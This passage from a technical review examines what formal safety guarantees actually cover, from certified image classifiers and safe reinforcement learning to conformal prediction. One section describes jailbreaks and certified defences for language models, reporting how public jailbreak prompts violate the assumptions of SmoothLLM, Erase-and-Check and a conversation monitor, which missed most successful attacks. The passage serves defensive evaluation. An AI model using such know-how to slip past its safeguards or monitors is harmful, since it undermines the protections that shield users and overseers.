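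Mangal and colleagues had already made the case for certificates in 2023. They consider resistance to small changes a minimum requirement for classifiers in security-critical uses, though they acknowledge that real attackers aren't limited to small changes and that few practitioners use certified defences. Nobody has a formula for "looks the same to a person", so researchers need a definition they can write down, and small changes are an obvious place to start. Certificates also end the cycle in which stronger attacks break each new defence, at least within the certified radius.

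These positions are mostly compatible. A classifier is faulty if it changes its answer when every value in an image moves by a third of a grey level, and a certificate proves that this fault is absent for the certified image. This is useful to know, but it is far from showing that the system is secure. Cullen and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a certificate implies "no inherent security", since it does stop an attacker who can make only small changes. Their concern about complacency is plausible, but they support it with an analogy to privacy guarantees rather than observations of people who use certified classifiers.

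The minimum-requirement argument also has a weakness, because meeting the requirement can make a classifier less accurate. Mangal and colleagues argue that accuracy, robustness and ease of certification do not conflict in theory if examples with different labels are far enough apart. But in practice, Hu and colleagues' network for a radius of 0.14 labels 57 per cent of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, while their network for a radius of 1 labels 41 per cent correctly. This would be a poor trade for a delivery robot that rarely meets a deliberate attacker, because it would fail to recognise more pedestrians on an ordinary day.

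### Certified defences for language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce something its safety training should make it refuse. SmoothLLM, published in 2023, adapts smoothing to defend against jailbreaks. It makes several copies of the prompt, changes some characters at random in each, runs the model on each copy and returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

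*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states SmoothLLM's certificate as a proposition. If $\alpha$ is the probability that a single altered copy does not lead to a jailbreak, the defence succeeds with $N$ copies with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2 \rceil}^{N} \binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^t (1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

This is the standard formula for the chance that at least half of $N$ independent votes go the right way. The difficult part is finding $\alpha$. SmoothLLM's proposition assumes that the text an attacker adds to the prompt is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak always fails once at least $k$ characters of that text have changed. This assumption may not hold, because the attacker chooses the text. Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs no assumption about how an attack behaves.

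Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on two seven-billion-parameter language models, using two known types of attack. The attacks' success rate fell steadily as more characters changed, but it did not drop to zero. They therefore replaced "always fails" with "succeeds with probability at most $\varepsilon$", and estimated $\varepsilon$ from measured success rates. In their worked example, attacks on one model succeed at most 5 per cent of the time after six or more changes, and they conclude that ten copies are enough for a 95 per cent chance of stopping an attack.

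This is more realistic, but it turns the certificate into a forecast based on known attacks. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume the attacker does not adapt to the defence while it is running, and they warn that their fitted curves may not apply to other attacks or models.

The definition requires every attack text to have a success rate of at most $\varepsilon$, but the measured success rate is an average over many texts. Suppose one text in 20 succeeds however it is changed and the other 19 always fail. The average success rate is then 5 per cent. If every copy has at least $k$ changes, the formula with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and ten copies gives the defence a failure rate of about three in a million. Its true failure rate is one in 20, because all ten copies of that one text succeed.

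*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) examines SmoothLLM and two other defences with formal guarantees. One of these, Erase-and-Check, removes up to $d$ tokens (word fragments) from the end of a prompt, one at a time. It runs a safety filter on each version and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. Its theorem states that adding up to $d$ tokens to the end of harmful prompts cannot reduce the detection rate below the filter's rate on the original prompts. This holds because one of the versions checked is the original prompt.

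This theorem does not require the attack to be fragile, and it covers new added texts. But it covers only harmful prompts with a short text added at the end (other variants of the method allow other positions). If the filter misses a harmful prompt on its own, the theorem does not guarantee that the prompt will be blocked when text is added. And since a flag on any version of a prompt blocks it, checking several versions makes the method more likely to block a harmless prompt.

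The other defence monitors a conversation turn by turn. Pratap and colleagues combined it with a classical alarm rule that adds up a suspicion score over time. For a given rate of false alarms, this rule provably has the shortest possible worst-case delay in the long run. The proof assumes that the score tends to fall in harmless conversations and rise once an attack begins, so the guarantee doesn't cover an attack that never raises the score.

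The audit tested the defences on six models with 14 to 35 billion parameters, using 100 jailbreak prompts from public sources, none tailored to the defences. These prompts did not have the form that the guarantees assume. Changing Erase-and-Check's limit $d$ did not affect how often attacks succeeded, as one would expect if the prompts had no added text to remove. The conversation monitor raised no alarm in 87.9 per cent of successful jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues chose its alarm rule themselves, so this result is stronger evidence against the assumption about scores than against the published defence. The theorems are still true, but an attacker can violate their assumptions without knowing which defence is in place.

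### Questions to ask about a certificate

A reader can put these questions to any certificate, for images or for text:

- Does the certificate cover the system that is actually in use, or a smoothed or specially trained version of it?
- What kind of change does it cover, and how large is the radius in terms a person can picture?
- Can the certificate be wrong, and if so, how often?
- What share of test inputs did the system both label correctly and certify, and how many inputs were there?
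- Does the system compute a certificate for each new input, and what does it do when it can't?
- Does the proof assume anything about how attacks behave, and could an attacker choose an attack for which this is false?

The most informative warning sign is a radius computed from an approximation of the network. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) treats most of the network as a linear function near the image to avoid running it on thousands of noisy copies of the image. For CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, the paper reports a certified accuracy at radius 0.5 of 81.1 per cent with this method and 0.8 per cent with ordinary smoothing.

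Ordinary smoothing with 100,000 copies measures $p_A$ to within a fraction of a percentage point, so sampling error cannot explain this difference. Lin and colleagues calculate a confidence bound, but it accounts only for random draws from the approximation, not for the difference between the approximation and the network. Their theorem about the approximation error concerns a later step and contains an unspecified constant. The radius formula requires a true lower bound on $p_A$, and without one, 81.1 per cent is an estimate rather than a certified accuracy.

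*RRISE* also replaces most of the sampling, with a second network that predicts the results, but it describes its guarantee differently. It calibrates the predictions on held-out data and claims coverage, meaning the predicted radii are valid for a chosen share of inputs. This is weaker than a certificate for each input, and it assumes that new inputs resemble the calibration data, which an attacker's inputs may not.

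A theorem can also state a stronger guarantee than its proof supports. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) re-examined AuditVotes, a smoothing method that discards some of the noisy copies before the vote. The AuditVotes theorem calculates the radius from each label's share of the remaining copies, but its proof uses the probability that a copy remains and gets the label.

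The difference can be large. Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$ and the method keeps 40 per cent of the copies, of which 95 per cent get one label and 5 per cent another. The formula gives a radius of 0.82 if it is applied to these shares of the remaining copies. It gives 0.44 if it is applied to the probabilities in the proof, which are 38 and 2 per cent.

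## What safe reinforcement learning promises

A guarantee about a policy has to cover whole runs, unlike a robustness certificate. Most papers on safe reinforcement learning state their guarantees in a mathematical framework called the constrained Markov decision process.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state for every combination of state and action. For a delivery robot, a state might contain its position and speed and those of the people nearby. The constrained version adds a cost for each step and a limit $d$ on the expected total cost. The task is to find a policy that solves

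$$\text{maximise } \ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

where $R_t$ and $C_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and makes later steps count for less. This matters for safety. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a decision every 0.2 seconds, a collision after 20 seconds counts for 37 per cent as much as one at the start, and a collision after three and a half minutes counts for almost nothing.

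The engineers or researchers write the cost function, and the algorithm takes it as given, so a hazard they leave out adds nothing to the cost. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) tests simulated robots on two tasks. In one, a robot incurs a cost of 1 for each step it spends beyond an invisible line on the floor. In the other, it collects apples and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb it touches. The simplest robot's limit in this second task is 0.1, or about one bomb every ten runs. A four-legged robot in the same task can also fall over, but the researchers chose to treat this as poor performance rather than a safety violation, so it reduces the robot's reward and doesn't add to its cost.

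The limit also applies only to the average cost. According to *Value-at-Risk Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), research in this area has mainly constrained expected cost rather than the risk of rare runs with very high cost.

### Constrained Policy Optimization and its bound

Achiam and colleagues' algorithm, usually called CPO, is the origin of many later methods. The abstract offers "guarantees for near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration", and a later passage drops the word "near". The algorithm repeats three steps:

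1. Run the current policy and record the rewards and costs.
2. Estimate each action's cost advantage, which is how much more future cost it leads to than the policy's usual behaviour in that state.
3. Choose the new policy with the highest estimated reward, among those whose estimated total cost is at most $d$ and whose action probabilities differ from the old policy's by at most a step size $\delta$, on average over the states visited.

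The cost estimate in the third step can be wrong even with unlimited data. It weights each state by how often the old policy visits it, and the new policy may spend more time in states that the old one rarely reached. Achiam and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting error. The expected total cost of the new policy is at most

$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, of the new policy's actions in any state.

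Suppose the discount factor is 0.99, the step size is 0.01 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The second term, the amount by which the theorem allows the total cost to exceed the limit, is then about 140. If each step has a cost of at most 1, the largest possible total cost is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Every policy therefore satisfies the bound, even one that is unsafe at every step of every run.

The paper's experiments make this worse by using a discount factor of 0.995 with the same step size. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the allowed excess is then about 563, while the largest possible total is 200 and the limits $d$ were between 0.1 and 10. Reducing the allowed excess to 1 with the same $\varepsilon$ would require a step size about 300,000 times smaller.

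A smaller $\varepsilon$ would tighten the bound, and $\varepsilon$ tends to shrink as the new policy gets closer to the old one. In the example with a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rules out some outcomes only when $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.07. But $\varepsilon$ is a maximum over all states, including those that no run has visited, so nobody can measure it. The step size limits only the average difference between the policies, so the new policy may still behave very differently in a rare state.

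Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that provably keeps to the limit if the first policy does. It penalises any change to the policy, so steeply for discount factors near 1 that learning might be very slow. They therefore chose the looser version above, and then approximated that too. The program they ran relies on several steps that the theorem doesn't cover. It replaces the reward and cost estimates with linear approximations and the measure of difference between policies with a quadratic one. It uses neural networks to estimate advantages from a finite number of runs. It checks each proposed policy against these estimates and shortens the step until the policy passes. If it can't find a suitable policy nearby, it takes a step that only reduces cost, which is sensible when the policy has already broken the limit.

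To allow for the errors, Achiam and colleagues add a safety margin. They increase the cost of a state by the probability that the robot will soon enter an unsafe state, as predicted by a model that the algorithm learns during training.

In simulations of a moving point, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, CPO kept the average cost close to the limit for most of training. The main alternative, a Lagrangian method, penalizes cost, increasing the penalty weight when the policy is over the limit and reducing it when the policy is under. It often overshot or overcorrected during training. A fixed weight did worse. For the four-legged robot, a weight of 1 led to enormous costs, and a weight of 5 led to a policy that earned no reward. Most of the published curves show the cost with the safety margin included, since that is what the algorithm controls. Without the margin, CPO did not quite meet the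 limit on the true cost.

CPO is therefore good for steering an average towards a target, but the arithmetic above supports Wachi and colleagues' view that it does not guarantee safety.

### Shields

Other methods offer stronger guarantees under stronger assumptions. A shield is a component that blocks or replaces actions that could, according to a model, lead to an unsafe state. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a hot-water tank. A learning algorithm is trained to save energy by opening and closing the inflow valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, outflow is between 0 and 1 litres per second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

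To build the shield, a program treats the problem as a game against the environment, which can set any flow within these ranges every second. The program finds all the states from which the controller can avoid an unsafe state forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that are sure to lead to such states. For example, it blocks the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because once opened, the valve must stay open for three seconds and could let in another six litres.

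The theorem is that every run satisfies the specification from the first second of training, as long as the real tank behaves in a way the model allows. This holds for any learning algorithm, however bad. The model has to include everything that can happen, but it doesn't need probabilities. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield blocks an action only if taking it would let some environment consistent with the model force a violation.

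This guarantee holds only while the environment follows the model. If a pressure surge pushes in 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres leads to an overflow. The game used in the proof counts any state in which the environment has departed from the model as a win for the shield. This is reasonable, since no shield can be designed for behaviour outside its model, but the theorem guarantees nothing from that moment on. An engineer can at least detect many such departures with a monitor that raises an alarm if, for example, the tank gains 3 litres in one second.

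### Shields that allow a small risk

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of harm may leave a robot with few actions to choose from. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) tested such a shield on a simulated robot in a slippery corridor with a pit. The shield allowed only 2 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices. Many researchers therefore let the shield allow a small probability of harm, but it is much harder to guarantee that the probability stays small.

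Suppose a robot is equally likely to arrive at crossing A or crossing B. At either one, it can wait safely or dash across, which always causes a collision. The specification permits a collision probability of at most 50 per cent. A policy that dashes at only one crossing meets this limit, but a policy that dashes at both always collides. If the robot arrives at A and starts to dash, the shield cannot determine what it would have done at B. A shield that allows dashing at both crossings is unsafe, and one that blocks dashing at either crossing interferes with a policy that met the limit.

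Heck and colleagues prove that a case like this exists for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. At these limits, no method of building shields can always make them both safe and free of needless interference. A shield can be both when the permitted risk is zero.

The $\delta$-shield, a popular design, does not guarantee safety. It blocks an action only if that action raises the risk by more than a chosen factor, so a policy can take a series of slightly risky actions until the total risk exceeds the limit. In a simulated power-management task with a permitted risk of 1 per cent, a variant of this design blocked nothing, and the agent reached a bad state with a probability of 48 per cent.

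Heck and colleagues' own shields start by allowing only the safest actions. They then add choices one at a time, after recalculating the worst that any policy could do with the enlarged set. In the same power-management task, they kept the risk to 1 per cent. In the corridor, with a permitted risk of 10 per cent, they allowed about 20 per cent of the agent's choices. A shield can add choices while the system is in use, but only between runs. If it changes during a run, the guarantee can fail even though each version of the shield is safe by itself.

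The guarantee assumes "full knowledge of the underlying MDP", which includes every transition probability. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) removes this assumption. Its method tries every action in every state many times, usually in a simulator, and calculates a range for each transition probability. The shield assumes the worst values within these ranges. The ranges all contain the true values with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent, and if they do, every policy the shield permits meets the limit on risk.

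Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under some technical conditions, the shield permits policies that earn as much reward as any safe policy can. This doesn't contradict Heck and colleagues, because the two kinds of shield receive different information. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues require the agent to divide up a risk budget before observing what happens next. On the way to the crossings, the robot has a budget of 50 per cent. It can assign 100 per cent to A and nothing to B, or the reverse, since either split averages 50 per cent, but it can't assign 100 per cent to both. The shield therefore has the risk limits for both crossings, including the one the robot doesn't reach.

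Three assumptions remain. The safety-relevant part of the world must have a finite number of states, and someone must be able to sample every action in each of them. The engineers must also either know which transitions are possible or assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability, because a thousand samples without a skid do not prove that skids are impossible. If that minimum is 1 per cent, the chance that 1,000 samples miss a given possible transition is at most about 1 in 23,000. A skid with a probability below 1 per cent could still go unnoticed.

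Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared their shields with ones that treat the estimated probabilities as exact. The latter often missed the required safety level when the estimates came from a small or moderate number of samples. The new shields met it, but they sacrificed reward when samples were few, and in one task the method could not construct a shield at all. Each safety measurement used only 15 runs, so the theorem is better evidence than the experiment. If the samples come from a simulator, however, the theorem applies only to the simulator.

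### Control barrier functions

The shields above track a finite number of states. For machines whose position and speed vary continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. This is a function $h$ of the state that is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it, and for which some available action always meets this condition:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -k\,h$$

Here $k$ is a positive constant, and more general versions replace $k\,h$ with another increasing function of $h$. The theorem is that a system that starts in the safe set and meets the condition at every moment never leaves it. The condition limits how fast the system can approach the boundary, and the limit falls to zero at the boundary.

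Suppose a robot must stay at least half a metre from a wall, and its motors set its speed directly. Let $h$ be its distance from the wall minus half a metre, and let $k$ be 1 per second. The robot may approach the wall at a speed of up to $kh$, which is 2 m/s when $h$ is two metres and 10 cm/s when $h$ is ten centimetres. A learned policy can propose any speed, and a filter between the policy and the motors reduces the speed if it exceeds this limit. The filter works during and after training, however bad the policy is.

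The filter needs the equations of motion, or at least equations with a known maximum error, to calculate how an action changes $h$. If a sloping floor can add up to 0.2 m/s to the robot's speed, the filter subtracts 0.2 m/s from the permitted speed and makes the robot back away when it is very close to the boundary. If the slope actually adds 0.3 m/s, the robot can end up as much as ten centimetres over the boundary. A slightly wrong bound does limited harm here, but it can do more on some other machines.

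A suitable action must always exist, so a robot that can't stop instantly needs an $h$ that includes its braking distance, much like the formula Mitsch and colleagues proved for obstacle avoidance. The theorem also requires the condition to hold at every moment, but a computer makes decisions at intervals. With $k$ equal to 10 per second, a robot ten centimetres from the boundary may approach it at 1 m/s. If it keeps that speed until its next decision 0.2 seconds later, it will be ten centimetres past the boundary.

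A valid $h$ is hard to find for a complicated machine, so some researchers train a neural network to approximate one, as Derajić and colleagues did for their robot among pedestrians. The theorem applies to a learned function only if someone has verified that it meets the condition throughout the safe set.

### SafeOpt and the bound on complexity

Sometimes engineers have no model but can make measurements. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, introduced an algorithm called SafeOpt for this situation, and one of their applications was spinal cord stimulation. It searches for the best settings of a device, such as the strength of a stimulus or the gains of a robot's controller, and every setting it tries must perform above a safety threshold:

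1. Begin with one or more settings that are known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that predicts the performance of each untested setting, with a standard deviation for the prediction.
3. Count a setting as safe if the prediction minus $\beta$ standard deviations is still above the threshold.
4. Among the safe settings that might be the best, or might help to enlarge the safe set, try the one with the most uncertain prediction.

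*Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) states the safety theorem for a version of SafeOpt extended to several constraints. With a chosen probability, every setting the algorithm tries is safe. This requires safe starting settings, measurement errors that are rarely large, and a known bound $B$ on the complexity of the unknown function that relates settings to performance. As in Vignola and colleagues' theorem, complexity is measured by the function's norm in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The SafeOpt theorem does not assume that the function is random, so it would hold even if an adversary had chosen the function within the bound.

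$\beta$ is $B$ plus a term for the noise, so an error in $B$ makes $\beta$ wrong too. Suppose the model predicts that a setting will perform 1.0 above the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise term is 2. If the engineers believe that $B$ is 2, then $\beta$ is 4, the lower bound is 0.2 above the threshold, and the algorithm may try the setting. If the correct value of $B$ is 4, then $\beta$ should be 6, and the lower bound is 0.2 below the threshold. The theorem then gives no reason to think the setting is safe, but the algorithm would still try it on a real device.

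Fiedler and colleagues, who concluded that engineers can't derive $B$, had earlier reported in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* that every implementation of SafeOpt and its variants they knew of used a rule of thumb in place of a valid $\beta$. This apparently included the experiments in the original SafeOpt paper. These implementations therefore had no safety guarantee, even though the papers contained a correct theorem. People used rules of thumb because the older formulas for $\beta$ were so cautious that the algorithm might never try anything new, and because nobody knew $B$. Newer formulas largely solve the first problem but still contain $B$.

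The group's own algorithm, LoSBO, replaces $B$ with limits on the measurement error and on how fast performance can change. Suppose the safety threshold is 5, a tested setting measured 8, the measurement error is at most 0.5, and performance changes by at most 10 for each unit of change in the setting. Every setting within 0.25 units of the tested one is then safe, since $8 - 0.5 - 10 \times 0.25 = 5$. The original SafeOpt already assumed a known maximum rate of change, so LoSBO's limit on it is not a new assumption. That limit can still be wrong, but an engineer is more likely to notice the error than with a wrong $B$.

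Others try to estimate $B$ from the measurements. *PACSBO* (2024) does this while assuming only that $B$ is finite. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) gives statistical guarantees for such an estimate and tests its algorithm in simulators and on a real inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to balance upright. Estimating $B$ is better than guessing it, but no finite set of measurements can rule out a narrow dip in performance between two tested settings. A guaranteed estimate must therefore rest on some further assumption about which functions are plausible, and a reader should look for it.

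### Learning unknown, random dynamics

*Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) extends this approach to machines with unknown equations of motion and random disturbances, such as a drone in turbulent air. The method starts with a control plan known to be safe and gradually tries others, learning how the machine moves and how likely it is to stay in the safe region. The result covers both training and use. According to the abstract, it "requires only mild smoothness assumptions" and an initial set of safe controls.

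The body of the paper adds several conditions. Somebody must be able to reset the machine to its starting conditions after each run, and at least one control must be known to bring it to a place where a reset is possible. According to a remark, the confidence margins also depend on known bounds on the norms of two functions, one for the probability of safety and one for the probability of a successful reset. These bounds are the same kind of constant as $B$ in SafeOpt, so the method removes the need for a model of the machine but keeps the assumption that Fiedler and colleagues criticised. Brogat-Motte and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a deliberately high value when the true one is unknown, which slows exploration. In their experiments, the confidence margins are among the settings to tune.

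Their definition of safety is also weaker than the abstract's phrase "ensuring system trajectories remain within predefined safe regions" suggests. The formula requires only that the machine has a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$ of being in the safe region at each separate moment. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and every run leaves the region for a tenth of its duration, at a random time. At any given moment nine runs in ten are inside, so the requirement is met even though no run stays safe throughout.

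The theorem also requires a number of runs per control that grows faster than the number of controls tried, with a constant factor that it does not specify. The experiment, on one simulated machine moving in two dimensions, tried 1,000 controls and estimated their safety from 200 simulated paths, which may or may not be enough. The abstract says the learned model permits checking the safety of "any given control", but the theorem bounds the error only for controls in the set the method has certified. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the mean squared error of the predicted safety probabilities was 0.70 over the controls tested, which is very large for numbers between 0 and 1. The model probably erred by underestimating safety, because this type of model predicts a safety probability near zero where it has no data.

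### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

A method can be safe while it learns and produce an unsafe policy, or the other way round.

| Method | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian methods | No bound | Average cost within the limit, if training converges |
| CPO | A bound that excludes nothing at typical settings | The same bound |
| Shields for zero risk | Every run is safe | Every run is safe while the shield stays on |
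| Shields with estimated probabilities | Risk within the limit, once somebody has collected the samples | The same, while the shield stays on |
| Control barrier functions | Every run is safe | Every run is safe while the filter stays on |
| SafeOpt | Every setting tried is safe, with high probability | The chosen setting is safe if the machine does not change |

A shield's guarantee holds only while the shield stays on. Alshiekh and colleagues describe a version in which the shield replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the replacement. The learner therefore has no reason to avoid the unsafe action, and the best policy it finds may include it. An engineer who removes the shield after training, perhaps to save computing time, could release a policy that is more dangerous than one trained without a shield. Punishing the learner for each replaced action does not guarantee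 that the final policy contains no unsafe actions either, as Alshiekh and colleagues point out.

Some methods also move the danger to an earlier stage. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' shield protects the robot during training, but only after somebody has tried every action in every state, including the actions that cause collisions. This is harmless in a simulator, but on a real pavement it would cause the collisions the shield is meant to prevent. SafeOpt and Brogat-Motte and colleagues' method avoid this by starting from something already known to be safe, but their theorems don't cover how that was established.

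### Questions to ask about a safe learning method

- Who wrote the cost function or the specification, and which kinds of harm have no cost?
- Does the limit apply to the average cost, to the probability of harm at each moment, or to whole runs?
- With the paper's own settings, is the bound lower than the worst result that is possible at all?
- Did the experiments use the algorithm in the theorem or an approximation of it?
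- Which constants does the user have to supply, and how did the researchers choose theirs?
- Where did the first safe policy, the safe starting settings or the initial data come from?
- Would anyone notice during use that the model or one of the constants was wrong?
- Does the released system still contain the shield or filter that made training safe?

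## Statistical guarantees and the data they cover

Statistical guarantees require a sample of past cases and the assumption that new cases resemble them, rather than the model of the machine that shields and barrier functions require. Conformal prediction is the best-known statistical method of this kind, and it works on top of any existing predictive model.

### Conformal prediction step by step

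Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version. Suppose a delivery robot's classifier gives each label a probability, and the engineers want sets of labels that contain the correct one 90 per cent of the time:

1. Collect some labelled images that the classifier did not see in training, say 99 of them. These are the calibration data.
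2. Give each image a score of 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. A high score means the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest. In general, with $n$ images and a permitted error rate $\alpha$, take the score at position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new image, output every label whose score would be at most 0.8, which means every label with a probability of at least 0.2.

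If the classifier gives a new image probabilities of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.15 for "lamp post", the set is "pedestrian or cyclist". The theorem is

$$\Pr\big[Y \in C(X)\big] \ge 1-\alpha$$

where $X$ is the new image, $Y$ its correct label and $C(X)$ the set. Its one condition on the data is exchangeability, meaning that every order of the old and new images is equally likely. Someone who received all 100 images in a shuffled pile could only guess which one was new. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. The new image's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and the set contains the correct label if the rank is 90 or lower.

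Researchers call this guarantee "distribution-free" because it holds for data of any distribution, provided the distribution doesn't change between calibration and use. It also holds for any classifier, however bad, so the sets may not be useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the sets are random collections of labels, just large enough for the required coverage. With ten possible labels and 90 per cent coverage, such a set would contain nine labels on average.

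Coverage varies less between calibration samples when the samples are larger. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90 per cent target, the true coverage is typically between 88 and 92 per cent, which Angelopoulos and Bates consider good enough for most purposes. Stricter targets need more data. If the permitted error rate is one in 1,000, about one in seven calibration samples of 1,000 images gives a true error rate above two in 1,000.

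### Coverage for subgroups

In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) imagine a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug should lower their blood pressure. As in the earlier example of adults and children, overall coverage can be good even when the ranges are wrong for everyone in one group. If 4 per cent of patients are under 25 and the ranges are wrong for all of them but right for 99 per cent of the other patients, overall coverage is still about 95 per cent.

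A patient aged 20 would want 95 per cent coverage among people exactly like them. Earlier researchers had proved that if patients differ in continuous measurements such as weight, no distribution-free method can provide this with ranges of finite average width. Hardly anyone matches a previous patient exactly, so the data can't rule out that people with this combination of measurements respond differently.

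A weaker requirement is 95 per cent coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the patients. Overall coverage of 99.5 per cent achieves this, because if the error rate were above 5 per cent for a tenth of the patients, it would be above 0.5 per cent overall. This makes the ranges much wider, and Barber and colleagues prove that no distribution-free method can make them substantially narrower while meeting the requirement.

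The task is easier if the engineers name the groups in advance and calibrate separately for each one, but they then need enough data from every group. A sample of 1,000 patients contains about 40 who are under 25. Calibrating on 40 cases leaves an 8 per cent chance that the group's true coverage is below 90 per cent. With fewer than 19 cases, the method can achieve its 95 per cent target only with an infinitely wide range.

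### Seldonian algorithms

Conformal prediction limits how often a set misses the right answer, which may not be the harm that matters most. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, let the user define the harm. The user of a "Seldonian" algorithm supplies a measure $g$, which is positive if a trained model behaves undesirably, and a tolerated probability $\delta$. The algorithm $a$ must satisfy

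$$\Pr\big[g(a(D)) \le 0\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

where $D$ is the training data and $a(D)$ the model that the algorithm returns. In one application, the model predicted students' grades, and the undesirable behaviour was a large difference between its average errors for men and for women.

A typical Seldonian algorithm chooses a candidate model with one part of the data and uses the rest to calculate an upper confidence bound on $g$. It returns the candidate only if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise reports that it found no solution. Reporting no solution always counts as acceptable, so an algorithm that never returns a model also meets the requirement.

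The tolerated probability, $\delta$, applies to a single use of the algorithm. If $\delta$ is 0.05 and the engineers respond to each failure by trying again with fresh data, the chance that they have accepted an undesirable model can reach 51 per cent after 14 attempts. The guarantee also assumes that future students resemble those in the data.

### Factuality guarantees for language models

In 2024, Mohri and Hashimoto adapted conformal prediction to language models. As *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) explains, their method splits an answer into separate claims, gives each a risk score and keeps only the claims that score at or below a threshold. The method calibrates this threshold on questions with labelled claims so that, for example, at least 90 per cent of filtered answers contain no false claim.

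A claim counts as false only if the labeller marks it false, and the labeller is often another language model. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) notes that systematic errors by its labelling model can make the target less meaningful in practice. If the labeller misses a false claim in 5 per cent of filtered answers, a 90 per cent guarantee that an answer contains no false claims supports only 85 per cent.

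*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on short biographies, mathematics problems and search queries. An answer counts as factual even if the filter removes all its claims, and at high factuality targets the filter often left little or nothing. The paper therefore also measured how many answers kept at least one claim, and how many still contained enough correct information to answer the question.

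They then deliberately broke exchangeability by calibrating on claims by GPT-4 and filtering claims by Qwen3-4B, a small open model. Factuality sometimes fell below the target, most clearly for mathematics. But both this calibration set and the matched one used for comparison had only 50 examples. With so few, true coverage at a 90 per cent target can easily range from 82 to 96 per cent even without a shift, so small shortfalls could be chance.

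In a second test, which gives stronger evidence, Chen and colleagues replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, and factuality dropped sharply as the share of false claims rose. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target but left far more answers empty. An operator would also need to know roughly how many false claims to expect.

Other recent methods change what is guaranteed or how the guarantee is achieved. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (2026) aims to produce a set of answers that includes at least one correct answer, without identifying which. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) favours answers with high factuality scores instead of deleting claims afterwards, and reports more useful answers. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses scores from the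 model itself to offer "finite-sample, distribution-free factuality guarantees" for models that work with images and text. "Finite-sample" means the guarantee does not require unlimited data. Better scores preserve more true claims, but the guarantee still depends on correct labels and on new questions that resemble the old ones.

### How coverage falls when the data change

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) explains that if the calibration data and the new data come from different distributions, coverage falls by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

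Suppose engineers calibrate a robot for 90 per cent coverage in summer. In winter, a tenth of its images show snow, which never appeared in the calibration data, and the rest are like the summer ones. The distance between the summer and winter distributions is 0.1, so coverage is at least 80 per cent. In the worst case, the robot is wrong on every snowy image and coverage is 81 per cent. If half the images show snow, the bound drops to 40 per cent, and if nine in ten do, it drops to zero.

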